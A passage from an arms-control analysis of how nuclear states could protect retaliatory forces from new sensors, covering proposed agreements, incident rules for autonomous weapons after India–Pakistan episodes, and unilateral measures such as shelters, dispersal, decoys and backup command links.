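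A pledge between the great powers would not bind anyone else. An agreement between Washington and Moscow, for example, would not have barred Ukraine from attacking Russia's warning radars, as it did in 2024. Respect for the safety of civilian nuclear sites has also weakened. South Asian Voices (2026) cites the recent strikes on Iran's nuclear infrastructure and Russia's seizure of the Zaporizhzhia power station in 2022. A state that has seen these attacks might reasonably doubt that a promise would protect its missiles.

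### Gottemoeller's three options

Gottemoeller thinks that if sensors expose mobile missiles and submarines, the nuclear states could negotiate agreements to declare one another's retaliatory forces off limits, make their own behaviour more predictable, or control some of the technology.

Sanctuary would be a promise not to target those forces. Outsiders cannot check it, because target plans are secret and easy to change. Gottemoeller therefore sees it mainly as a foundation for other measures, including technical limits that would make the promise more believable.

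Measures to improve predictability could include data exchanges, talks about how each side keeps its forces safe, and secure communication between leaders. The states might even agree on ways to defend their retaliatory forces directly. An old treaty rule forbids interference with the satellites that each side uses to verify an agreement, and Gottemoeller also suggests extending it to the many new kinds of sensor.

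That rule could help an attacker, because a sensor that can count launchers might also help find them. But counting launchers takes far less information than finding them to attack. A state could show all its launchers at their garrisons a few times a year and hide them the rest of the time. Any new rule would therefore have to protect occasional counting without banning the jamming and camouflage that prevent continuous tracking. The extra information would most benefit countries with poor sensors and would be riskiest for countries that rely on hiding.

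Gottemoeller admits that the history of technology control "is not encouraging". Commercial companies also own some of the sensors, which their customers use for farming, insurance and mapping. Treaties that limit hardware will not be enough when the military advantage lies in software. But she points out that the same sensors and data analysis could make other limits easier to verify. She would also keep limits on nuclear weapons so that no state could suddenly expand its arsenal.

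### Rules for incidents with autonomous weapons

Rules for avoiding accidents may be easier to agree on, since neither side would have to give up a weapon. Scharre and Lamberth suggest rules for how autonomous ships should behave near other vessels and how armed autonomous systems should signal before they use force. Each navy could write its own software, and others would judge only the ship's behaviour. But a software update could quickly change that behaviour.

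An incident in the May 2025 conflict shows the need for such rules. India sent a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, to look for Pakistani radars near Sargodha. General Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, has said that it may have accidentally hit the nuclear facility at Kirana Hills after failing to find a radar, according to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026). India denies targeting the facility.

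An incident agreement could require autonomous weapons to avoid declared nuclear sites and to come down somewhere safe if they found no target. It could also require each country to call the other when one of its weapons went astray. Both countries would benefit, because neither wants an accident to be mistaken for an attack on nuclear forces. But jamming could lead a drone into a forbidden area, and a government might describe a deliberate attack as a malfunction. The agreement also would not protect secret sites unless their owner revealed them.

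Rules for crewed ships show how much to expect from rules for uncrewed ones. A 1991 agreement between India and Pakistan requires their warships to stay at least three nautical miles apart, but two of the ships collided in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *India protests Pakistan warship collision* (2026) reports that India accused the Pakistani ship of breaking the agreement. The agreement did not prevent the collision, but it gave India a specific violation to allege.

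### Protection without agreement

A state can protect its forces without trusting its rival or inspecting anything, though the rival may find the same measure either reassuring or alarming. Gottemoeller lists active defences, decoys, electronic countermeasures and tougher weapons among the options. She warns that no defence is perfect and thinks the realistic aim is for some weapons to survive.

| Measure | Why it might calm a rival | Why it might alarm a rival |
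|---|---|---|
| Shelters | the owner has less reason to fire early | they could hide extra missiles |
| Short-range drone defence | it can't stop the rival's ballistic missiles | very little, unless it grows into missile defence |
| Dispersal | routine patrols make a surprise attack less useful | sudden dispersal looks like preparation for war |
| Decoys | the owner can feel safe with fewer real missiles | they can look like a larger arsenal |
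| More submarines | the owner can wait before retaliating | they may be able to fire from close range |
| Backup command links | leaders can wait for better information | they may suggest plans for a long nuclear war |

A light shelter that stops small drones could not withstand a cruise missile, so empty shelters are useful too. Suppose a state hides 150 launchers among 450 identical shelters. An attacker that has only 150 missiles and cannot tell which shelters are occupied will destroy about 50 launchers even if every missile works. To show that it has no more than 150 launchers, the state could let inspectors open a random selection of shelters, and it could then move the launchers.

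Short-range defences combine guns, jammers, nets and cheap interceptors. If they stop 90 per cent of drones, an attack with 20 drones still has about an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one through. They would therefore work best for giving launchers time to leave a garrison. They are probably the least alarming measure in the table because they do not weaken the other side's ability to retaliate.

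Dispersal is more reassuring as a routine than as an emergency measure. If a state with 150 launchers always kept a third of them away from their garrisons, a surprise attack on the garrisons would miss 50 launchers. With three warheads each, those launchers could deliver 150 warheads, far more than 44 interceptors could stop. Routine dispersal would wear out vehicles, tire crews and raise the risk of accidents. The state could also announce large dispersal exercises in advance, much as the 1991 India–Pakistan agreement requires 15 to 90 days' notice of major military exercises. In a crisis it probably would not give notice, and a launcher force that had stayed in garrison until then would look much more threatening when it moved than one that dispersed routinely.

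Decoys are cheaper than launchers, but they work against Gottemoeller's predictability option unless the state tells its rival how many real launchers it has. A rival that mistook decoys for missiles might build more missiles of its own.

Russia and China would need years to build enough submarines to rely on them more, and would still face the geographical problems that led them to prefer land-based missiles. Sending launch orders to a submerged submarine is also harder than sending them to a launcher on land. RAND researchers have suggested that American attack submarines stay away from the protected waters where Russia keeps its missile submarines, and that Russian attack submarines stay away from American coasts. This would make both countries' missile submarines safer. But each side would have trouble spotting violations, because attack submarines are built to avoid detection. The US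 Navy would also lose opportunities to track Russian submarines.

Péczeli recommends strengthening command systems and adding backups. She suggests, for example, putting small transponders for nuclear communications on satellites that have other uses, so that losing one satellite would matter less. This would also increase entanglement, because an enemy that attacked an ordinary communications satellite might cut a nuclear link without knowing it. Backups on separate ground networks or aircraft would avoid that problem, though they would probably cost more.
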